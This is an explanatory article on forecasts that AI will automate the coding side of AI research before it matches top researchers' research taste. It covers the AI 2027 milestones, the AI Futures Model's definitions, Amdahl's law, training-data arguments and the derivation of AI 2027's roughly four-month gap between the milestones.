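# Forecasts that AI will automate coding before research taste

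## What do the forecasts mean by automated coding and automated research taste?

AI companies already use their models to help build better ones, and a small body of forecasting work tries to predict when the models will do that job without people. Several forecasts published between 2023 and 2026 predict that AI will take over the programming first and match the best human researchers at research taste later. Research taste is the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Between those two milestones, people would still decide what to investigate, while AI systems built and ran nearly everything.

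The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, a research group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. Two supplements explained the reasoning behind the scenario's dates. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would be able to do all the coding, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how quickly more powerful systems would follow. In December 2025 the group replaced both with a single quantitative model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which it has since revised several times. Many of the same terms appear in the new model, but some have different meanings.

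### One cycle of a research project

AI research is mostly experimental, and experiments use a lot of computing power, or "compute". In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of a company's compute goes to one big training run and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to test and debug code. Ideas that work in miniature get a small-scale test, the most promising of those get a larger one, and a few eventually go into the big run.

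A single project in that month repeats a cycle of steps. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model is being trained on text it has already learned, and that skipping this text would save compute.

| Step | In this example | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Suspect that skipping familiar text would save compute | Taste |
| Choice of experiment | Decide to try it on a small model first, and what to compare it with | Taste |
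| Code | Write the filter and fit it into the training program | Implementation |
| Run | Start the runs, watch them, fix what breaks | Implementation |
| Interpretation | Judge whether the saving is real, whether it would survive in a bigger model, and what to try next | Taste |

Kokotajlo and Lifland call the two kinds of work experiment implementation and experiment selection. Implementation covers writing, running and monitoring the code, and selection covers everything that goes into deciding which code is worth writing.

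The boundary between coding and research taste is less sharp than it looks in the table. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the big loop as made up of smaller loops, which are made up of still smaller ones. A programmer who drafts a feature, sees it fail and picks the next thing to try is choosing experiments on a tiny scale. Monitoring also takes some taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect an AI coder to stop a run as soon as it is clear whether the idea worked, which requires judging the results.

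Not every forecaster separates automated coding from automated research taste. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts the automation of AI research as one quantity in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and leaves out later research taste. His model therefore has no interval between the two milestones, and its median date of late 2032 could stand for either.

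Sherburn (2026) divides taste further in *TasteVal*, counting the choice of interesting problems as part of taste but testing only how well an AI designs experiments and learns from their outcomes when the problem is fixed. The same AI coding agent writes the code for every system under test, so that differences in programming skill do not affect the scores. Sherburn measures taste in compute, so a researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the experimental compute, counting experiments run one after another, has twice the expert's taste. Similarly, in the AI Futures Model, better taste means more value from each experiment.

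### The milestones and how they changed

AI 2027's coding milestone is the superhuman coder (SC). To qualify, an AI system must do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using no more than 5% of its compute. For a company with 1,000 researchers that means 30,000 agents, each finishing in one hour a job that would take the best programmer thirty. (The speed is about finishing tasks. The AI need not write or "think" 30 times faster.)

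The definition explicitly leaves out coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. The forecasters did expect the first SC to have some research taste, but were slightly inconsistent about how much. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that its taste would be at least as good as that of the median researcher at a leading company, while Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed the 25th percentile in one calculation. In their main case, elite human scientists direct large teams of AI agents that carry out the scientists' plans.

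The second milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), extended the same requirements to the whole job of AI research. A SAR had to match the best human AI researcher at everything, including research taste, while being 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous.

The December 2025 model dropped those multiples. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder (AC). If a present-day AI company ran ACs on 5% of its compute, the ACs alone would get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without any AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

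The AC milestone compares a staff of only AIs with a staff of only people. If a mixed team beats either alone, a company could pass the milestone and still keep every engineer it has. The group calls AC "full automation" of coding, but the term refers to what AI could do, and companies might not automate all their coding straight away.

The definition of SAR changed in the same way. In the December model, an SAR must use 1% of the company's compute to match the research taste of a staff whose human researchers are all as skilled as its best one. It must also qualify as an AC using the usual 5%. The coding budget is larger because companies currently spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the milestone as another firing decision, in which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers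 than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

| Milestone | Skill required | Speed and number of copies | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC (April 2025) | The coding of the best engineer | 30 times faster, 30 times as many | 5% |
| SAR (April 2025) | The whole job of the best researcher | 30 times faster, 30 times as many | 5% |
| AC (December 2025) | All the coding | Enough to match the human coders working without AI | 5% |
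| SAR (December 2025) | All the coding, plus the taste of the best researcher | Enough to match a human staff that is all as good as its best member | 1% for taste, 5% for coding |

Because of these changes, comparing the gap between SC and SAR in AI 2027 with the gap between AC and SAR in the later model does not show whether the forecasters now expect a longer or shorter wait. Both milestones became easier to reach, by unknown amounts, so the redefinition alone could have lengthened or shortened the gap. The new SAR could even arrive before the old SC, because an AI with superb taste that codes only as productively as today's human staff would meet the December definition of SAR but fall well short of the April definition of SC. When the AI Futures Project compared its two models' forecasts of how fast progress would be after coding automation, it measured from SC in both.

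### A layoff that no company is considering

The AC definition is easy to understand but hard to apply. One reader of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 post complained that the definition rests on a decision no company faces. A company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would fall behind competitors that kept both, so nobody will run the comparison. The reader also described a spectrum. At one end, losing the engineers would be a catastrophe, and in the middle it would be a big but manageable setback. At the far end, the company has already let them go because they were no longer worth their pay. Unless companies cross that range quickly, it is unclear which point counts as AC.

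In its reply, the group conceded the weaknesses and asked for a better idea, saying it had considered various alternatives "which all seemed worse". Another reader suggested waiting until a company's spending on AI reaches some fraction of its payroll. That spending can be read from company accounts, but it depends on the price of AI as well as its ability.

Another reader of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), the same post on the forum LessWrong, asked in a comment how anyone would know that AC had arrived, since AI might speed up development tenfold or a hundredfold while one hard problem still kept the engineers in their jobs. By the layoff test, that depends on how much the problem matters. If the AIs are useless without human help on it, even a hundredfold speed-up falls short of AC. If they could work around it and still get more done than the engineers alone, the company has an AC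 and may not have noticed. If the interval that starts with AC lasts only a few months, people could easily still be arguing about when it began after it has ended.

### The part of the order that is true by definition

The claim that automated coding will come before automated research is partly a matter of definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that coding is a subset of AI research, so SC cannot come after SAR. Similarly, under the December definitions, a SAR must also qualify as an AC, so SAR cannot come first.

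An AI with the judgement of a great scientist that still cannot handle a large, messy codebase meets neither milestone. If it later learns to program well enough, it becomes an AC and a SAR on the same day. So if taste came first, the interval in these forecasts would be zero, never negative. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this when they write that the first SC "may even be a full SAR if coding is the last skill needed".

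The forecasters claim that when AI can do all the coding, it will still lack much of the taste of the best researchers. They expect this mainly because good code is easier to recognise and reward in training than good judgement. The dates on which AI systems passed the two milestones would show how long the interval was, but coding coming no later than SAR would not in itself be evidence for their claim. Tests that measure taste separately, before coding is fully automated, would be better evidence.

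### Measuring progress towards the milestones

The forecasters first relied on time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes, so its 80% time horizon was 15 minutes. Forecasters could extend the trend in METR's measurements.

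The measurements did not establish what horizon an SC would need. In April 2025, Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

By August 2026 the group preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimates of uplift as 2 at the time of writing and 20 when AC arrives. It is clearer what level of uplift corresponds to AC than what time horizon does, but good data on uplift are hard to get because engineers' own impressions of their speed are unreliable.

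METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of one way around this. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure measures uplift over an older AI on a single task, not uplift over having no AI.

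The AI Futures Model places AI systems on a scale of effective compute, which combines the compute used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains with three times the compute, and its algorithms now need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown sixfold. This calculation depends on what counts as the same result. As the AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026, defining effective compute requires a separate measure of capability, and it looks increasingly doubtful that a single quantity of training compute determines what an AI can do.

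The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. If one week with AI improves algorithms as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. Since December 2025 the group has called this "AI software R&D uplift". The comparison excludes any significant increase in compute, so it covers only part of AI progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to growing training compute, so a large multiplier speeds up overall progress by only about half as much.

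These numbers are easy to confuse. Lifland and colleagues stress that making overall AI progress 1.7 times faster is a much bigger deal than making a company's employees 1.7 times more productive. Employees also have to wait for compute, and they can become far more productive before overall progress speeds up by that much.

### Amdahl's law

A standard formula from computer science shows why a huge coding uplift can produce a modest progress multiplier. Let c be the share of a project's time that goes to coding, and s the factor by which coding speeds up. The rest of the work, 1 − c, takes as long as before, and the coding shrinks to c/s. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole project:

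speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

A ten-day project might consist of five days of coding and five days of thinking and waiting for runs to finish. If coding becomes 100 times faster, those five days of coding shrink to 0.05 days (24 minutes of an eight-hour day), and the project takes 5.05 days. That makes the project 1.98 times faster, and even infinitely fast coding would make it only 2 times faster.

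Kwa's model for METR uses this limiting case, 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of all AI research work that AI has automated. It assumes that f was between a quarter and a half in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2. Under this formula, no amount of extra work on the automated tasks can make up for slowness in the others. The AI Futures Model allows a little of this substitution.

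Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up coding about 100 times but research only about 5 times, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. A fivefold gain is still large. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up coding 100 times would achieve it only if coding originally took up about 81% of research time.

Their estimate does not depend on such a high share, because they expect companies to reorganise the work. If coding were almost instant, a company could give most of its compute to its most valuable project for a while, without leaving the chips idle while the team writes the next program. It could also favour smaller experiments and have AI agents catch bugs before a run wastes compute. Amdahl's law assumes the other work stays fixed, but these changes would shrink it. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against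 Amdahl's Law* criticises the scenario on this ground. The disagreement is about how much of the waiting and deciding near-instant coding could remove while people still make the decisions.

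## Why do forecasters expect coding to be automated first?

The dispute over Amdahl's law arises only if AI can do all the coding while people still make the research decisions. Forecasters expect this mostly because of how AI systems learn. They can train on plentiful code that a computer can check, but good research decisions leave few records and take a long time to prove right. The prediction that coding will be automated first is newer than the general idea that AI will automate AI research, and not all early forecasts included it.

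### From a rising tide to two milestones

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He borrowed the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human skills as a landscape and AI as a rising tide that floods the low ground first. In Davidson's model, effective compute sets the water level. His best guess was that AI able to do all the tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do the first 20%. In his simulations, the median time between the two was about three years for the whole economy and a little over four for the tasks in software and hardware research.

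Davidson's model includes harder and easier tasks but does not specify which research tasks are the hard ones. When AI has automated half of the work, people move to the other half. Davidson assumes gradual automation and makes no prediction about coding or taste. If he had labelled the hardest tasks "research taste", the model would have produced something like the later forecasts.

For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed eight AI researchers about their work and which parts of it AI might automate within five years. They disagreed widely about the speed of automation. Two expected agents that would write code and run experiments from a plain-English description, two expected only a modest effect, and the other four expected something in between. But all eight expected automation over that period to centre on implementation, such as coding and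 debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Owen used their answers to rate each step of the work.

| Step | Ease of automation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | Needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
| Detailed planning of experiments | Unclear | Researchers disagreed about how formulaic it is |
| Writing prototype code | Easier | Coding assistants were likely to keep improving |
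| Making code efficient at large scale | Unclear | Opinions of AI's reasoning and reliability were mixed |
| Debugging | Easier | A fix is easy to verify |
| Organising training across many chips | Unclear | Training data lack many of the details |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | The work is often repetitive |
| Analysing results | Harder | Needs deep reasoning in new situations, and high reliability |

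The split between tasks that are easy and hard to automate does not exactly match the split between implementation and taste. The researchers were unsure about getting a training program to run efficiently across a huge number of chips, which is implementation. They were also unsure about detailed planning, some of which research advisers already delegate. The sample was only eight people, and most of them stressed that they had little confidence in their predictions.

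Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put dates on a similar sequence in June 2024. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, describes a possible path in which a "proto-automated-engineer" with blind spots in other areas arrives in 2026 or 2027, and "proto-automated-researchers" able to do more than 90% of the job follow in 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner considered coding one of the easier domains to train, and expected AI to be far better than humans at it by the time AI matched them at its weakest skill. He doubted that this uneven phase would last more than a few years.

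Owen's interviewees and Aschenbrenner both predicted that coding would be automated before research taste, and AI 2027 made this order explicit with its two milestones. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, the time between the milestones depends partly on how good AI's research taste already is when coding is automated.

There was also a practical reason to start with coding. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says that the group could extrapolate METR's time horizons to automated coding and then reason about what would happen afterwards. It had no such trend for research taste. This helps explain why the forecasts start with coding, but it is not a reason to expect AI to automate coding before research taste.

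### Plentiful data and quick checks

An enormous amount of code is public, along with the bug reports and corrections that followed. Kokotajlo and Lifland give this supply of natural data as one reason why implementation is easier to automate. There is much less data on research taste. Papers mostly describe experiments that somebody ran, usually ones that worked, whereas much of good taste is deciding which experiments not to run, and the conversations where researchers explain those decisions don't get published. Aschenbrenner tells of an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments, and a senior researcher would say there was no need because the result was predictable.

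This reason would no longer hold if companies could train AI on their own records. A large AI company has logs of many experiments, including failures, and often the messages in which researchers decided what to try next. Aschenbrenner thinks AI systems could easily acquire superhuman intuitions by training to predict the outcomes of millions of experiments. Such training might not be enough for research taste, since predicting how a proposed experiment will turn out is easier than thinking of one worth proposing.

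The ease of checking code probably matters more than the quantity of data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Another program can score code automatically by running it against a set of tests and recording whether it passes. A company can also use the tests to create synthetic data, by having a model write a million solutions and keeping only those that pass.

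AI has improved very quickly at tasks of this kind. Jack Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) tracks scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems try to fix real problems in software projects and their fixes are tested automatically. The best score was about 2% in late 2023. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in 2026, close to the most the benchmark can measure.

No comparable program can score the decision to try one experiment and drop another. Kokotajlo and Lifland contrast checking whether code passes its tests with judging whether research contributes substantially to its field. They think AI companies may have to invent new training methods to overcome this difference.

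But passing tests is only part of coding, and the argument is weakest on the rest. A superhuman coder must also write secure, clean code that does what the scientist in charge intended, and Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that this too is hard to score reliably. If companies learn to reward it, perhaps by having one model grade another's work, the same method might work for research with some tinkering. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest several research tasks to train on. An AI could manage a team of coding agents that tries to replicate a paper or beat the best published result. It could predict an experiment's outcome before it runs. A model whose training data stop six months ago could try to name the most promising breakthroughs made since then. At least some of these tasks have answers that people can look up or measure.

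### Slow and noisy feedback

Even when the results of a research decision can be measured, measuring them can take a lot of computing time. Suppose a company wants to grade 100,000 attempts. If each attempt is a piece of code that one chip can test in a minute, the grading takes about 1,700 chip-hours. If each attempt is a choice of experiment, and finding out whether it was a good choice takes eight chips a full day, the grading takes 19.2 million chip-hours. These numbers are made up, but an experiment that uses eight chips for a day is small by the standards of a leading company.

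The feedback can also be misleading. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen's shorter account of the same interviews, quotes a researcher who says that some new training methods never worked on small models but do work at scale. An AI that learned its taste from small experiments would learn to reject those methods. Another researcher asked what to conclude when an agent tests a new architecture and reports failure, since the architecture may be bad or the agent may have written faulty code.

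Feedback would be much less of an obstacle if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones. Aschenbrenner suggests that automated researchers might start by learning to use the first 1% of a large run, or a miniature version of it, to predict whether the run would succeed.

Automated coding should also make research taste easier to train. If an AI coder rarely makes mistakes, a failed experiment is more likely to mean the idea was bad, so the AI choosing the experiments gets clearer feedback. The experiments would still need about as much compute, except where bugs had been wasting it.

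### Long projects and few examples

A coding task can be finished in minutes, but it may take months to find out whether a research programme was a good idea. Training on whole projects of that length could need far more compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that a superhuman coder might learn from medium-sized coding projects equivalent to months of work, while a superhuman researcher would have to learn from research by large teams of agents, equivalent to years of work.

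Davidson had already considered the effect of "horizon length", meaning how long a model has to think for each data point it learns from. Going from ten seconds to a month, which is about 260,000 times as long, would multiply training compute by more than 100,000. If short-horizon training were enough for the first 20% of tasks but the rest needed long-horizon training, Davidson's gap would be larger than his best guess of 10,000.

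This obstacle disappears if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, and Lifland expects that they largely will. He argues that going from tasks that take a person one minute to tasks that take five may require many new skills, but an AI that can complete a 100-year task already has nearly everything it needs for a 500-year one. Both would require the same abilities, such as making plans and correcting errors. Lifland admits that he has had trouble stating this intuition formally. Better algorithms could also reduce the cost of training on long projects, although finding them would take time.

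Research may also demand learning from very few examples. Software engineers mostly work with languages and tools that thousands of people have used before, while a scientist on the frontier may have to draw the right lesson from three odd results in a kind of model that nobody has built before. Present AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that this may be due to the architecture and the learning algorithm. If so, better training tasks would not fix it, and companies would have to solve a scientific problem. Kokotajlo generally dismisses claims that AI is about to hit a wall, but in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post he called limitations in data efficiency and continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job) especially plausible.

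AI might make up for this with more experience. Aschenbrenner points out that automated researchers could read every machine learning paper, study every experiment in the company's history and learn in parallel from all their copies. With that much experience, they would meet fewer situations that were new to them and might not need to learn as quickly as a person. This would help less with research that departs sharply from earlier work, because they would have little relevant experience to pool.

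Coding may instead lead because companies have worked harder on it. The essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that the industry is small and can pursue only a few priorities, which is why almost the only competent agents in 2025 were coding agents. If only lack of effort held research taste back, a company could close the gap by changing its priorities. But the essay also argues that companies are pushing hard on every part of AI research at once, so delays there reflect real difficulty. If so, lack of effort probably doesn't explain why AI lags at choosing experiments, though it may explain why it lags at tasks outside AI research, such as booking holidays.

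### The companies' goals

OpenAI's goals follow a similar order. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported that the company had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

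The 18 months between these dates are not OpenAI's estimate of the time between automating coding and automating taste. An intern that works under direction could fall well short of replacing every software engineer. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, so it could reach the 2028 goal without reaching SAR, the point at which human researchers are no longer needed. Both dates are also targets, which show what the company hopes to build and in what order, but are weaker evidence than a forecast from someone who isn't announcing a product.

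OpenAI's description of its own work is more informative. People there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Between January and August 2026, agents' output grew in every kind of research work, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. This matches what Owen's interviewees expected two years earlier. The measure exaggerates the difference, though, because OpenAI counted tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces. A decision about what to study next may take one paragraph, while the code to carry it out may take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of agents' tokens even if they did all of it.

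In May 2026 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a probability of at least 60% that AI research and development with no human involvement would happen by the end of 2028. By that he meant an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor. He too puts engineering first, since he thought that AI could already automate vast amounts of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety", but that it was not yet clear how much of the research it could do.

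Clark differs from the AI Futures Project over how much taste the job requires. He thinks AI research is mostly more like building with Lego than discovering general relativity. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. But usually researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. Much of the remaining work is rerunning known experiments with different settings, which AI can help to choose. Clark wrote that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but might not need to, because systems without creativity could still improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with new insights.

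If he is right, AI could build its successors without people before its research taste matched the best human researcher's. Such an AI would not be a SAR, and a company might well keep its best researchers to make faster progress. But they would no longer be essential, and the interval would matter less than the forecasts suggest.

As evidence about AI's creativity, Clark cites a project in which mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. AI has already gone much further in mathematics since then. But as Clark suggests, mathematics may be unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check a formal proof much as it can check a program, so we should expect success there if the argument from quick checks is right. That success is weaker evidence of how well AI can choose an experiment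 whose value will be unclear for months.

### Why coding might not come first by much

People have a poor record of guessing which skills will be hard for machines. In the 1980s Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but fell far short of a one-year-old at perception and movement. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite this observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, as a reason the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. They gave that possibility a 15% chance.

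The paradox could easily apply to taste. Taste looks difficult because few people have it, and those who do took years to acquire it. But a person can follow only a limited number of experiments in a career, while a model could learn from millions. Sensing that an idea resembles others that failed is a kind of pattern recognition, which neural networks excel at. Some of the best ideas have also been simple. Aschenbrenner's list of some of the biggest breakthroughs of the previous decade includes adding a layer's input to its output and fixing a mistake in earlier work. The last thing AI learns could instead be some dull part of software engineering that no one thinks of as a skill.

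This objection applies more strongly to Owen's interviewees than to Kokotajlo and Lifland. The interviewees judged tasks partly by how much deep reasoning they seemed to need, and such impressions have misled people before. Kokotajlo and Lifland's arguments about data and checking depend on how training works, not on what seems impressive in a person. Those arguments also fit one of Moravec's own examples, draughts, which has fixed rules and a clear winner.

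A second argument is that a great engineer and a great scientist may have mostly the same skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that the two might differ in what they know but not in how they plan or notice that they are stuck. Lifland describes these shared skills as long-horizon agency: breaking down a problem, telling whether an approach is making progress, catching mistakes and switching to something else. Models already know a great deal about machine learning. If they lack agency, the training that makes them reliable on huge coding projects would also give them most of what they need for research, and they would develop research taste along with coding ability or soon after.

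This argument fails only if taste includes something beyond knowledge and agency. That could plausibly be a sense of which questions will matter. One researcher can pick better problems than another who is equally well read, persistent and quick to admit a mistake. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from unwritten knowledge, which a model could learn from company records.

The skills that coding shares with research also make some coding hard to automate. Large software projects require judgement about what to build, what to leave out and which shortcuts will cause trouble in a year's time, and feedback on those decisions is also slow and ambiguous. One of Owen's interviewees gave the example of an agent that has to work out how to raise a model's score on some measure from 75% to 80%, a task an engineer might well be given. The essay *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI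 progress for years* argues that training data for projects lasting months are scarce, and that AI 2027's superhuman coder would have to work reliably on such projects. The shortage could delay AGI by years, or even decades.

If that is right, the usual reasons for expecting taste to lag also apply to the last part of coding. Coding would then be automated late, and taste would have more years to improve, so the interval between the two would be short. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept part of this. They think that most of the barriers that could prevent a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also prevent a superhuman coder that year.

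## How did AI 2027 arrive at a gap of about four months?

In the AI 2027 story, OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August, five months later. The calculation behind the story gives a slightly shorter wait. If SC arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect SAR in July, with an 80% chance that it comes between March 2027 and March 2028. (The team had settled the story's dates before it stopped adjusting the numbers.)

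AI 2027 starts with the human-only time, which is how long OpenBrain's researchers would need to get from an SC to a SAR without using the SC. It then divides this time by the progress multiplier to account for AI's help. At a constant multiplier of 5, four years of human work would take 0.8 years, or nearly ten months. The forecast is shorter because the multiplier rises to 25 along the way.

### How long people would need on their own

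To estimate the human-only time, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that OpenBrain can change only its software. The number of researchers and chips stays the same, and no training run may use more computation than the one that produced the SC. They then consider four cases for what the SC would still lack.

| What the SC still lacks | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
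| Research skills that cost no more compute to train than coding did | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| Research skills that cost much more compute to train | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
| A scientific advance, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

Kokotajlo and Lifland support the 15% case with Moravec's paradox. In this case, the skills that make an AI a superb coder carry over to research, so it reaches the two milestones together.

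In the 25% case, the SC is a poor researcher only because nobody trained it to be a good one. Engineers would have to design, build and test new training tasks. They would have enough compute to start training as soon as the tasks were ready, so the wait depends on how quickly they can build them.

Research skills might instead take too much compute to train, because an AI could learn them only from very large projects. With its supply of chips frozen, OpenBrain would have to keep improving its algorithms until the training fit within the compute it had.

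In the last case, new training tasks would not help because the learning method itself is inadequate. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such a barrier to take years to overcome, but not decades. They point to game-playing AI, which they say took about a decade to get from AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, to EfficientZero, which learns from far less data.

AI 2027 summarises the four cases as a 15% chance of zero years and otherwise a median of 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. Weighting the cases directly gives about the same median but a longer tail, with a 10% chance of more than about 12 years. A later passage gives a 10% chance of more than 20 years, so the upper end of the range was not firmly settled.

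No data went into these figures. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and Kokotajlo and Lifland accounted for this only in their intuitive estimates of the total. In the August 2026 interview with AXRP, Lifland called the human-only time the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask people about it.

### Why a superhuman coder would make progress five times faster

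The multiplier of 5 comes from a list of ways a company could use almost instant coding to get more out of the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a range for each.

| Effect of the SC | Guessed effect on the speed of research |
|---|---|
| Compute can go to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Experiments can be smaller | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Fewer bugs and failed runs waste compute | 1.2 to 2 times |
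| Experiments can be more elaborate and test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Identical AI agents share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The biggest effect comes from concentrating compute. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the compute for experiments. Giving that team all of it today might make the team only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would sit idle or do unimportant work while the team wrote its next program. With an SC, the next program would be ready almost at once, so the team could go about five times faster. The overall gain is smaller because the other teams would have to wait.

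Multiplying the five ranges gives a speed-up of 5.8 times, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded this down to 5 after considering reasons to go higher or lower. One reason to go higher was that an SC would also help a little with choosing experiments, which the list leaves out. But when they extended the same list to a SAR, the result was too high for them to believe, which suggested going lower.

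In Lifland and Jurkovic's companion forecast of when SC would arrive, Lifland's median for the SC's multiplier was 8.5. So the two halves of AI 2027's forecast used different estimates of how useful an SC would be, though both are within the range that Kokotajlo and Lifland thought plausible.

### Why a superhuman researcher would make it 25 times faster

Although SARs are 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human researchers, progress would not be 900 times faster, because the SARs would have no more chips than the humans had. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the actual speed-up in three ways.

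| Method | Multiplier | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| List the further speed-ups and multiply them by the SC's 5 | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
| Build the answer up from surveys about speed, numbers and skill | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Adjust researchers' direct guesses about a similar scenario | 24 | 5 to 112 |

The list that produced 417 has seven more factors. The largest is a two- to eightfold gain from many AI researchers putting far more thought into each choice of experiment. The total felt too high to Kokotajlo and Lifland, and they set it aside.

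The build-up from surveys starts with today's staff, sped up 30 times. For every hour of thinking, each person now has only a thirtieth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland had asked six AI safety researchers on Slack how fast they could work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. They lowered this to 40% because researchers at leading AI companies depend more on large experiments. Extending the pattern to a thirtieth of the compute, they got 22%, and 22% of 30 is about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)

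AI 2027 then multiplied the 7 by 3 for the extra workers and by 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher. It also applied a penalty for making the workers so alike, with a guess that between 25% and 95% of the gain would remain. The result was 26.

The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey of eight friends who were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked them how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, more than the 4 they had guessed beforehand. Because a real company already has some excellent researchers, they assumed that replacing its present staff would bring only half of this gain on a logarithmic scale. That is the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

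Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes earlier interviews with five researchers at AI companies about a similar scenario, in which a company replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. A main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 1.5 to 20 times as fast as it is now, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because the question covered all AI progress and they wanted the effect on software alone. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for skill, which gave 24.

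AI 2027 settled on 25 after two methods gave surprisingly similar results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which came from the same eight friends. If making everyone as good as the best researcher brought no gain, both would have given about 10. The starting points were also uncertain. If AI 2027 had kept the Slack group's 60%, the first step of the build-up would have given 14 instead of 7.

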